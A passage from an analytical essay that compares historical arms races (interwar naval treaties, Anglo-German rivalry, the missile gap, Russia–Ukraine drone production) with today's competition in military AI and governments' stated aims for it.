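The Japanese navy's figures support his argument about Tokyo. They appear in *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a study that former Japanese officers prepared after the war. At the end of 1941 the navy thought the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, compared with less than 320,000 tons for Japan. It expected the Americans to make 47,900 military aircraft in 1942, while its own suppliers made 4,000.

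On 1 November the navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, told his colleagues that the fleet had a very good chance of winning the early battles, but he could not be confident of victory if the war lasted into a third year. Four days later the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, argued that each day of delay made things worse. He said Japan could not keep up with the United States in an arms race, and American defences in the Philippines were improving rapidly. The treaty Japan had abandoned would have barred the Americans from building new bases there.

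Officers writing after a defeat had an interest in showing that they had been cornered, but the navy's forecast of American aircraft production for 1942 was close to actual output. Japan's decision to attack ran against one of Fearon's results, in which the state that can build faster attacks first. Fearon's two states begin with nothing, while Japan began with a large fleet close to the fighting. This gave Japan, the slower builder, a reason to attack before its advantage disappeared.

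Maiolo's "spiral" differs from the spiral model that Jervis described, in which both rivals want only safety. Maiolo says that Germany's challenge to the status quo caused the European arms race and that Hitler's determination to fight made a European war inevitable. He thinks the arms race determined when the war came and how far it spread. About Japan, he says only that one can imagine its leaders choosing differently. Someone who believes that arms races require an expansionist state could accept almost all of this.

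Maiolo's evidence that the status-quo powers armed in time is mostly European. When Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands had 4,204 tanks to Germany's 2,439 and nearly twice as many guns, but they still lost. The Pacific was different because, by Maiolo's own account, the United States only marginally increased its forces for most of the 1930s. In late 1941 the Japanese navy believed that the Americans could immediately use at most 2,600 aircraft against it, and it had 3,300 of its own.

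The Pacific case gives some support to both sides of this debate. The American programme was big enough to convince Japanese leaders that they would lose a long race, but most of the ships would not arrive until 1943 or later. For about two years, the ships on order frightened Japan more than they deterred it, and they could not yet protect the United States.

### American restraint and American speed

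American policy changed several times during these twenty years, so one can examine what followed each change. The last column of the table lists other likely causes of those outcomes.

| American policy | What Japan did next | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1921: offers to scrap ships and threatens to outbuild everyone | Accepts 60% and cuts naval spending | Recession; the limits on Pacific bases |
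| 1922–32: builds less than the treaties allow | Stays within the limits, but its army takes Manchuria | Depression; Soviet industrialisation |
| 1933–34: starts building up to the limits | Demands parity and leaves the treaties | Purge of the navy's treaty supporters; success in Manchuria |
| 1940–41: expands far beyond the old limits and cuts off oil | Attacks | War in China; German victories in Europe |

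Neither restraint nor a faster buildup had a consistent effect. A decade of American restraint did not prevent Japan from seizing Manchuria, although a few more cruisers probably would not have prevented it either. Grew believed that restraint had done some harm, because Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build up to its treaty strength. He cited the Soviet ambassador, who had heard from a prominent Japanese that Soviet military preparations were the main deterrent to an attack on the Soviet Pacific coast.

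Grew therefore wanted the United States to build up its fleet. He guessed that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments", and that it would look for a compromise once the Americans had reached their treaty limits. He had good economic reasons for thinking so, but he was wrong. The American programme still had years to run when Japan withdrew, so nobody learned how Japan would have responded to a finished fleet. His mistake is still instructive, because he had just spent several pages describing Japanese armed forces that might ignore the country's interests and commit "national suicide".

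Naval limitation succeeded in 1921 because Harding had a building programme that others feared and was willing to stop it, and because the Japanese government could make its admirals obey. By 1941 the main dispute was over Japan's conquests in China and South-East Asia, which no ratio of ships could settle. Record, an American strategist who studied the decision for war, considers Japanese aggression the root cause but thinks that miscalculations on both sides led to the attack. He gives Japanese pride and the threat of economic destruction as the immediate reasons.

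### Who learned to use the aircraft carrier

According to Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Britain's Royal Navy introduced the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first thought of its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned carriers into mobile airfields that could strike on their own. Japan began the Pacific war with a carrier attack on Pearl Harbor, and American carriers did much to win it.

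Japan and the United States both innovated, though only Japan was expansionist, so aims did not decide who innovated. Both faced the similar problem of having to fight across an enormous ocean. Dingman thinks the treaties encouraged American innovation. Without forward bases, American admirals had to find other ways to project force, and in 1925 their chief recommended longer-range submarines and more carrier aviation. The treaty also let the signatories finish unwanted capital ships as carriers.

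Japan innovated for different reasons and less completely. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, considered aviation the navy's most urgent task and expected Britain and America to be "kowtowing" to Japan before long. Other admirals spent heavily on Yamato-class battleships and neglected intelligence and defence against submarines. Britain was satisfied with the existing order and had the strongest navy in the 1920s, but it lost its technical lead in using the aircraft carrier, which it had invented.

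### Ships and software

A government that expects its rival to overtake it in military AI could be tempted, as Japan was in 1941, to attack before that happens. The danger would be greatest where one side had more weapons ready but the other had announced much larger orders, for instance of autonomous drones. The Japanese navy could predict its relative strength in 1944 because warships take years to build and the American programme was public. A rival's factories are still visible today, but nobody can forecast its software three years ahead with similar confidence. That uncertainty could make officials less willing to risk a war, or it could lead them to assume the worst.

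The naval treaties are a much weaker guide to AI. Negotiators in 1922 could list every battleship, measure its tonnage and agree on how to destroy it. AI has no equivalent of tonnage, and a government could delete a military model in front of inspectors while secretly keeping a copy. Large data centres are the closest equivalent to capital ships because they are expensive and hard to hide, but the same data centre can serve both an army and a bank.

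Even with ships, openness depended partly on what governments chose to disclose. Japan could not hide a battleship's existence for long, but it did hide the guns and armour of the Yamato class. In the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps), the United States, Britain and France agreed to exchange information about naval construction, but Japan, the country they most needed information from, did not take part.

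The declared 5:5:3 ratio let each government check that it was not falling behind, but it also kept the Japanese public aware that their country ranked third. Military AI has no official ranking for nationalists to resent, but it also has no agreed level at which both sides could stop.

The limit on Pacific bases may be easier to copy than the limits on ships. It restricted where a fleet could operate effectively, and new docks and guns in a harbour were easy to see. Two governments might similarly agree to keep armed drones out of a stretch of sea or away from each other's missile submarines. To check compliance, they would need to know only whether the drones were there, not how good the other's software was.

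## Arms races with and without an expansionist state

Japan after 1931 both wanted to expand and feared other states, so its history cannot show how much each motive contributed to its arms buildup. Comparing rivalries in which the states had different aims is somewhat more informative. Britain and the United States quarrelled over cruisers in the 1920s, though neither wanted anything the other owned. Germany built a fleet against Britain before 1914 for reasons that historians still dispute. Around 1960 the United States expanded its missile force after badly overestimating the Soviet one. In 2022 Russia set out to conquer Ukraine, which had no expansionist aims toward Russia.

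### Cruisers in the 1920s

Cruisers were smaller and faster than battleships, and navies used them to scout for the main fleet and protect merchant ships. The Washington treaty left cruiser numbers unlimited, and Britain was the first to start building them afterward. In the following years, it began building warships with nearly double the total tonnage of new American and Japanese ones, according to Dingman's U.S. Naval Institute article.

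The British wanted many small cruisers with six-inch guns to patrol the sea lanes of their empire. The Americans had few overseas bases, so they wanted large ships with a long range and eight-inch guns. Each side found the other's preference suspicious, though neither preference implied a plan to attack. A New York Times correspondent called the British preference a trick, because merchant ships could carry six-inch guns but nothing heavier. Americans also remembered that the British blockade had obstructed their trade before they entered the First World War.

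*Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) describes how these differences caused the 1927 Geneva conference to fail. Britain asked for about 608,000 tons of cruisers, and the Americans refused to discuss anything above 400,000. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, complained that only two navies could threaten Britain's, and both countries had come to Geneva to limit their fleets.

Admiral John Jellicoe argued that Britain needed 70 cruisers. The battle fleet needed 25, leaving 45 to protect trade. Twelve of those would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, so the other 33 would have to cover 80,000 miles, or roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles. Fanning points out that this reasoning suggested no number of cruisers would be enough.

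Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, thought the Americans wanted equality for prestige and would build slowly if Britain did. Lord Lee, a former head of the Admiralty, wanted to grant them equality for much the same reason, since they probably wouldn't build up to the limit. Everyone agreed that war between the two countries was "unthinkable". The Spectator (1927), discussing a point David Lloyd George had raised, asked why the British did not act as though that were true.

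The rivalry between Britain and the United States, two contented powers, depended partly on Japan, which neither fully trusted. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told the American ambassador that a large American programme would lead Japan to build more, and that Britain would then have to build more still.

The admirals were another reason. Lisio (2014) argues from Admiralty records in *War at the Peace Table* that David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, misled his Cabinet and the Americans. Beatty had recently learned of secret weaknesses in Britain's cruisers, and he hoped to use the conference to reduce them and preserve Britain's naval supremacy. He secretly rejected President Coolidge's offer to let Britain have more small cruisers in return for equal overall fighting strength. On the American side, Rear Admiral Frank Schofield thought "we could quite well afford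 to break up the conference".

The talks collapsed on 4 August, and Anglo-American relations sank to their lowest point of the period, according to Hall (1982). Coolidge then asked Congress for more ships, and in 1929 it authorised 15 cruisers. Britain, by contrast, decided to build only one of the three cruisers planned for the next year, Time reported that winter.

*British Naval Policy* recounts that in 1930 a new British government accepted a limit of 50 cruisers against the Admiralty's wishes. The London treaty gave Britain 339,000 tons and the United States 323,500, both below the ceiling that the British had found unacceptable three years earlier. Neither country's aims towards the other had changed, but both had new leaders who wanted an agreement, and the Depression had made ships harder to afford.

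The cruiser rivalry shows that two states without expansionist aims can compete in arms. It is a poor example of a race, though, because they demanded far more ships than they built. Neither lost much when the Geneva talks failed, so the loss from falling behind, *d* in Baliga and Sjöström's model, was small.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

Germany began its naval build-up with laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted at least two German battleships for every three British ones, which he thought would give Germany a chance of winning in the North Sea. According to Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016), secret German documents leave little doubt that the fleet was a challenge to British sea power, and historians mainly disagree about the motive.

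Some historians think Tirpitz wanted to use the fleet to pressure Britain into giving up colonies and influence. Others think the government hoped a popular fleet would rally the middle classes behind the monarchy and against the socialists. Kaiser Wilhelm II's craving for status was probably a factor too. Only the desire for colonies would make Germany expansionist in the narrow sense, and Germany could pursue colonies without invading Britain.

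1914-1918-online finds that German building became a primary concern of British naval policy only after the German navy bills of 1906 and 1908, and after Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet. Before then the Admiralty was planning against several possible enemies, so some British ships that look like replies to Germany were built for other reasons.

The events of 1908 and 1909 are much better evidence of action and reaction. Germany's 1908 law sped up its building, while Parliament approved only two new capital ships, which left Britain with 12 built or under construction to Germany's ten. Alarm followed, according to Weapons and Warfare. For 1909–10 the same Parliament authorised eight more, four of which it would cancel if Germany agreed to negotiate. Germany didn't agree, and Britain built all eight.

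By August 1914 Britain had 29 modern capital ships and Germany had 17, short of the ratio Tirpitz had sought. The naval race was already slowing because Germany had begun to prioritize its army. The war began with a crisis in the Balkans. Military Strategy Magazine attributes the wider arms race of those years to the great powers' habit of using their forces to intimidate one another. States can do that for limited gains, without wanting to conquer anyone.

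Knowing Tirpitz's real motive probably wouldn't have changed Britain's response much. Britain imported most of its food, so losing control of the sea could have meant starvation regardless of the winner's intentions. In 1912 Churchill called the British navy a necessity and the German one more of a luxury. In a 1927 *Punch* cartoon that Fanning reproduces, Britannia makes the same complaint to America: "your trident's mainly a luxury, while mine's an absolute necessity."

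Britain thus used the same argument against Germany, which it feared, and the United States, which it expected never to fight. When the argument failed, Britain outbuilt Germany but accepted equality with the United States. The rivals' different aims may explain this, but so may money, because Britain could afford to outbuild Germany but not the United States.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and two months later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. American intelligence then estimated that the Soviets might have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

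The missile gap was in America's favour. Satellite photographs helped to show this, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was at the low end of that range or below it. Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the earlier overestimates by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

Khrushchev's government wanted to change the existing order. In 1958 it demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and its boasts made the demand more frightening. American officials overestimated Soviet forces but may have been right about Soviet aims. The case is useful because their opinion of those aims stayed roughly the same while their estimate of Soviet strength fell sharply.

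The American build-up continued anyway. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, yet the next month Kennedy asked for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara's figure was partly a compromise with Congress and the Air Force, which had wanted far more. In a speech that year he conceded that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

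The Soviet Union started far behind but caught up. By 1972, when the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers of launchers, it had about 1,600 ICBM launchers completed or under construction. The false estimate helps explain why the American programme grew so quickly, but it cannot explain why the programme continued after the estimate was found to be false. In the four-step argument, a status-quo power has less reason to accelerate if its expansionist rival is weak, but American leaders did not slow down after learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union was weak.

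### Russia and Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. Seven months later it announced the annexation of four more regions, including areas it had never captured. A state that wanted only safety would not need to write its neighbour's provinces into its own constitution, though some of the fear behind Moscow's long-standing complaints about NATO expansion may be sincere. Ukraine wants its own land back, and although its troops held part of Russia's Kursk region for several months from August 2024, Kyiv never claimed it as Ukrainian territory.

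Russia was much better armed than Ukraine before its full-scale invasion. In 2021 it spent about 11 times as much on its armed forces, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Fearon's model predicts that the status-quo state will usually arm more, but Ukraine was too poor to deter Russia by itself.

Once the war was under way, both sides greatly increased their drone production. Ukrainian officials put the country's output at about 300,000 in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024. Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that Russia produced more than 1.5 million in 2024. For 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million "first-person view" drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. Ukraine's foreign intelligence chief expected Russia to make about two million of them.

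Russia leads in long-range attack drones. In January 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, said Russia was making about 400 Shahed-type drones a day and wanted to reach 1,000. Iran supplied the original design. All these figures come from governments at war and measure different things, so only large differences between them mean much.

#### How much of this is AI?

Most of the drones contain little AI. A pilot flies them by radio. The enemy tries to jam the signal, and even without jamming it often fails in the last few hundred metres, as the drone drops behind trees or buildings. One remedy is terminal homing, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software on the drone follows the target's image and steers towards it without further help. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit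 their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, less than half of one per cent of its total drone output. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Those kits would equip less than one per cent of the drones Ukraine planned to buy, though Ukrainian firms were also making cheaper kits of their own. The drone race in Ukraine was therefore still mostly a race to manufacture drones cheaply, and AI was a small but growing part of it.

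Both armies also found a way to defeat jamming without AI. They use drones that unwind a thin glass fibre as they fly, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures. Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale, in 2024. War creates strong demand for a solution to jamming, but not necessarily for an autonomous one.

With terminal homing, a person still chooses the target, but some newer systems choose targets themselves. In *US, China race to build AI weapons* (2026), Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian cite two US officials who said that Russia was building versions of its Lancet drone that could circle and pick targets autonomously. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia was already using another drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine's security service said that some drones in its June 2025 raid on Russian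 bomber bases switched to AI when they lost their signal and continued along a planned route to targets that people had chosen.

This evidence suggests that Russia may have gone further than Ukraine in letting machines choose targets, but the evidence is lopsided. Ukrainian and American officials have an interest in publicising Russia's autonomous targeting, and Ukraine has good reason to keep quiet about its own.

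#### Did the defender accelerate more?

Ukraine was ahead of Russia in the number of drones, and it created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, about a year before Russia did. SIPRI estimates that Ukraine spent 34 per cent of its national income on its armed forces in 2024, while Russia spent about 7 per cent. But Russia's total military spending was still more than twice as large. According to the two governments' own figures, Russia's drone output also grew faster between 2023 and 2024, roughly elevenfold compared with Ukraine's sevenfold.

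Ukraine's lead in small drones probably owes as much to its shortage of shells and soldiers as to its being the defender. A drone costing a few hundred dollars could partly substitute for both, and an attacker with the same shortages would have had the same incentive to build them. Russia started with more artillery and had less reason to change, but it copied what worked in Ukraine's drones. Within about three years the two sides were building quite similar weapons, even though one was attacking and the other defending.

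#### Spread to countries at peace

The war has given other countries a reason to arm and an example of how to do it. After around 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, European leaders began planning a "drone wall" along their eastern border. Frenkel and colleagues report that Poland, Germany, France and Britain are among the countries rearming, partly because of doubts about the Trump administration's commitment to NATO. India, Israel and Iran are also investing in military AI, and widely available technology has allowed countries such as Turkey and Pakistan to develop new weapons.

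Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Skills also reach non-state groups. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and Ukrainian investigators later looked into reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. The attacks had begun to rise before those reports appeared, and so far human skill has spread more than AI.

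Russia's aims started the war and so helped cause this arming, but a government in Ankara or Delhi can study the results without fearing Russia. One expansionist state can therefore speed up military AI development in countries it does not threaten, and those countries may then worry their neighbours.

### The four cases compared

| | Who moved first | What each side wanted | What they built | How it ended |
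|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cruisers, 1922–30** | Britain | Britain: safe trade and naval supremacy. United States: equality and free trade by sea. | Less than they demanded. Congress authorised 15 cruisers in 1929; Britain cut its next programme from three to one. | Treaty in 1930 |
| **Britain and Germany, 1898–1914** | Germany | Germany: disputed; perhaps colonies, status or support at home. Britain: control of the sea. | 29 modern British capital ships and 17 German ones by 1914 | Germany turned to its army; war then began over the Balkans |
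| **Missile gap, 1957–72** | Soviet Union, with the first ICBM | Soviet Union: Western troops out of Berlin, and safety. United States: to deter attack and keep its position. | 1,054 American ICBMs by 1967; about 1,600 Soviet launchers by 1972 | Agreement to freeze launchers in 1972 |
| **Russia and Ukraine, since 2022** | Russia | Russia: Ukrainian territory, and perhaps a weaker NATO. Ukraine: its own territory. | In 2024, about 2.2 million Ukrainian drones and 1.5 million Russian ones | Still at war in spring 2026, in its fifth year |

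States generally armed more when they had more to lose. Britain and the United States could live with a disagreement about cruisers, while falling behind at all was too dangerous for Ukraine. An expansionist rival can give a state more to lose, but Britain's dependence on imported food and the power of nuclear weapons had a similar effect. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since the clearest expansionist case is also the only one in which the rivals were fighting throughout.

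### Arming that a state needs and arming that harms it

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself and its other vital interests. If the state's situation requires a build-up, arming is rational even if it provokes a war, because the alternatives would be worse. A build-up poorly matched to the state's situation is "suboptimal" because it leaves the state less safe and makes war more likely than necessary.

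Whether a state's arming matches its needs is a separate question from whether the state is expansionist. A status-quo state can arm far more than it needs to, or too little. Ukraine clearly needed its build-up after 2022. Germany's fleet before the First World War is the standard example of arming too much, because it was very expensive and helped push Britain towards France and Russia.

Glaser applied the test to the German navy, the German army of 1912–14, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and American nuclear forces in the Cold War. Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, was surprised that nearly all the states had armed against their own interests. He doubted such cases could guide present policy, because they all involve great powers of roughly equal standing. The cases are also famous races, and scholars tend to pick races that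 turned out badly, so we cannot infer from them how common suboptimal arming is.

The missile gap also raises the problem of whose information to use in judging a weapons programme. If American leaders in 1958 believed they might soon face 500 Soviet missiles, a crash programme was a reasonable response. By the end of 1961 they knew that this number was too high. A programme can therefore be rational when a government begins it and suboptimal three years later, so the government needs a way to stop it.

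A 2022 article on hypersonic weapons in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists applies Glaser's idea in a way that also fits military AI. It accepts that China is aggressive and Russia revisionist, but warns against rushing to match every new weapon, because fears of falling behind in nuclear competition were often overblown and costly. An expansionist rival gives a state a reason to arm, but not necessarily a reason to rush any particular weapon.

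### What the statistics can show

After 1918 many people agreed with Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, that the arms race had made war inevitable. According to History News Network, the 1930s seemed to support the opposite lesson, because the democracies had apparently armed too little. Researchers later tried to settle the question with quantitative studies.

In 1979, Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre borrowed, examined 99 disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71. The political scientist Paul Diehl could not reproduce this result. Wallace had split the world wars into many separate disputes, which inflated the result, and his method could mistake one country's build-up for a race. Diehl counted wars after three of 13 arms races and after nine of 73 disputes without an arms race,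 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) applied both men's measures to several sets of disputes and found a positive link between arms races and escalation to war every time. In one test, 26 per cent of disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Many of the races that had seemed to end peacefully were between countries that were at war within five years. In later work, Sample found the link among major powers only before 1945, and found it unlikely to hold between a major and a minor power.

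Such a link does not show that arms races cause wars. States that expect to fight tend to arm first, so a plan of conquest could produce both the race and the war. The figures also do not show that arming keeps the peace. Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases in military spending have only a small deterrent effect.

These studies measure spending or troop numbers rather than aims, which is the bigger difficulty for the claim about expansionist states. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou argue that such data can identify only "mutual military buildups". Two countries may increase their spending together by coincidence, or because each fears a different country. Many researchers treat a long-standing rivalry as evidence of motive, but Greece and Turkey have been rivals for most of two centuries and have built up their forces only in some of that time. Some datasets record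 no build-up between them at all, despite four wars.

Nioutsikos and colleagues give an example of what spending figures leave out. After Greece defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans ordered two modern battleships. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later, so the Greek prime minister and a senior staff officer began to consider attacking first. Then the First World War broke out and Britain confiscated the Ottoman ships. Someone looking only at spending might see the orders, but would need records of what leaders said to learn how close they came to a preventive war.

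The method also leaves out some of the most important cases. Wallace, Diehl and Sample all began with disputes in which states had threatened or used force. The cruiser rivalry never led to such a dispute, so it could not count as an arms race that ended peacefully. Studies built this way mostly exclude contented states, so they cannot measure how often those states race.

Historical and diplomatic evidence can help fill the gap. In their 2014 article *Racing toward Tragedy?*, Liff and Ikenberry reserve the term "security dilemma" for rivals that both have defensive aims. Where at least one side appears to want to change the status quo, they look for a real conflict of interests. They find both kinds of competition in Asia, sometimes mixed.

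*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* comes closer than other statistical work to measuring states' aims. It tests what makes arms races begin and finds them most likely between rivals that dispute territory and when a leader has recently taken office. The finding about territory fits the view that races start because a state wants land, while the one about new leaders fits the view that uncertainty about what the other side wants starts them.

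## What governments say they want from military AI

Statistics provide little evidence of what states want, so it makes sense to look at what governments have said. Their statements can be compared by asking whether each government wants dominance, parity or only defence, whom it sees as the threat, whether it connects AI with any territory, and what limits it accepts on its own use of AI.

### The United States

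American officials are unusually open about wanting to be far ahead. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Donald Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The defence chapter in AGORA's archived copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states the goal of maintaining America's "global military preeminence".

That chapter names no rival. Elsewhere the plan directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI. These comparisons would cover rivals' capabilities but not their intentions. The plan treats China as a competitor for influence over international rules, and it orders research into whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

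In the January 2026 strategy, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, set the goal of "Military AI Dominance" and said that "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector was fuelling the race. In *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, likewise promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry". Hegseth also wanted to stay ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries", so rivalry was part of the reason for haste. But if both men meant what they said, the department would want to hurry even if its rivals were content with the existing order.

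The two documents differ on risk. The White House conceded that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed research to fix this. Six months later, Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also ordered the Department of War to put "any lawful use" clauses in its AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses.

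The Pentagon had accepted stricter limits in 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, governability, requires a way to switch a system off. Hegseth didn't repeal the principles, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

American aims look more modest in the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), which came out two weeks after the AI memorandum. Its stated goal is to stop anyone from dominating the United States or its allies, "not to dominate China". The department plans to do this through a "denial defense", with forces that could defeat an attack along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. But in the Western Hemisphere the department wants military dominance, along with guaranteed access to Greenland and the Panama Canal. The strategy mentions AI as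 a way to improve weapons production and does not tie it to any of these places.

A state could seek dominance in a technology and still have limited aims. But a Chinese planner would also notice that the department wants to be able to carry out "devastating strikes" on targets anywhere in the world, and forces that can do this could serve much larger aims than the strategy describes.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply drones and robots to the whole military. He attributed the spread of cheap, precise weapons to low-cost computing, superintelligence and commercial manufacturing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he also drew a lesson from Ukraine about adapting quickly, not about Russia's aims.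 In the same speech he introduced a study of future warfare that would identify "the domains that we must conquer". By "domains" he presumably meant areas of warfare such as space and cyberspace, but a hostile reader could easily take such jargon as a sign of expansionism.

### China

In 2017 China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics* interprets this as a goal of surpassing the United States. That is a fair reading, but most of the plan is about industry, research and public services. Its goal for defence is to use AI to support command decisions, war games and military equipment.

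Chinese strategists expect the "informatised" warfare of computers and networks to be followed by "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps run sensors, weapons and command. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It blamed the United States for intensifying competition among the major powers, said that Chinese forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and warned of "technology surprise". A frightened state would make these statements, but an expansionist state that needed time to catch up might also make them.

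In 2020 China made intelligentisation an official part of Xi Jinping's programme to modernise the armed forces by 2035, according to the Belfer Center. In its proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan, published in October 2025, the Communist Party called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces and of ways to counter such forces.

Xi has also called for "complete self-reliance" in AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, so China would have good reason to make its own even if it wanted only security. It would also want to do so if it planned a war, because it could expect tighter restrictions once the war began. Japan's search for its own oil and metal in the 1930s was similarly ambiguous.

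Even China's civilian goals have military consequences. Beijing promotes "military-civil fusion", which links commercial AI companies with the armed forces, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services on request. The Belfer Center cites researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. American companies also supply the US armed forces, so mixing civilian and military work is not in itself a sign of expansionist aims.

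China sounds more restrained when it addresses foreigners. In a position paper for the United Nations, it urged states not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which appeared three days after the American plan, deals mainly with civilian cooperation, shared infrastructure and the role of the United Nations. China has also supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the definition it proposed in 2018 covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

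### Russia and three smaller powers

Vladimir Putin made the most famous statement on the subject in September 2017, when he told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. The full remarks sound more like a warning about dependence on others than a plan for conquest.

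Putin's remark about AI was a poor guide to what Russia did next, and it gave no hint of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's defence ministry set up a department for AI that year, and Russian forces have since used drones that reportedly choose their own targets. Russia's claim to Ukrainian provinces is much better evidence of expansionist aims than anything Putin has said about AI.

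Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy sets the more modest goal of making the defence ministry the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation "for our size". In 2024 India published a framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. Israel is more ambitious. In 2023 Eyal Zamir, then the top official in its defence ministry, said Israel should become an "AI superpower".

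| State | What it wants | Whom it sees as the threat | Link between AI and territory | Limits it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | "Military AI Dominance"; with China, a "balance of power" | Unnamed "adversaries" in the AI strategy; China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in the defence strategy | None stated | The law; five ethical principles from 2020, now subordinate to the new strategy |
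| **China** | World leadership in AI by 2030; "complete self-reliance" | Mainly the United States | None stated | Human control in general terms; a ban on a very narrow class of weapons |
| **Russia** | A leading place, and no foreign monopoly | Mainly NATO countries | None stated, though it uses AI in a war for territory | Existing law; opposes new binding rules |
| **Britain** | To be the best "for our size" | Hostile states that use AI | None stated | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in attacks |
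| **India** | AI that its forces can trust | The framework is about reliability, not rivals | None stated | Its own principles; voted against a 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons |
| **Israel** | To be an "AI superpower" | Iran and allied armed groups | None stated, though it has used AI to find targets in Gaza | Existing law |

No government in the table presents AI as a means of taking land. That is weak evidence that none of them wants land, because an expansionist government would gain little by saying so.

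Several states can be safe, or among the world leaders in a technology, at the same time, but only one can be dominant. If American officials mean it when they say they want dominance, they would have to treat China's progress towards parity as a failure, even if China wanted nothing more than parity. Two governments can therefore have incompatible goals for AI without either wanting territory.

But the American armed forces also use "dominance" routinely. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, "air and space dominance" appears alongside the aim of restoring deterrence. Pilots have long used such language for control of the sky over a battle, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

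Most of these governments accept few firm limits. Quaranto's count in the Kroc Institute article found more than 120 countries in favour of a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The United States was among a small group of powerful countries that opposed discussing one. A state might refuse a treaty because it plans to attack or because it doubts that a rival would comply, so a refusal is weak evidence of its aims.

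### What comparative studies have found

Shkurti Özdemir (2024) makes one of the most detailed comparisons of the United States and China in *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*. The book applies the international relations scholar Barry Buzan's three explanations of why states arm. The first is that states react to each other. The second is that they arm because of domestic institutions such as defence companies, bureaucracies and political parties. The third, called the "technological imperative", is that technology keeps advancing and armed forces have to modernise to keep up.

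Shkurti Özdemir finds some support for all three but considers the technological imperative the main cause. If that is right, both countries would keep developing military AI even if they trusted each other.

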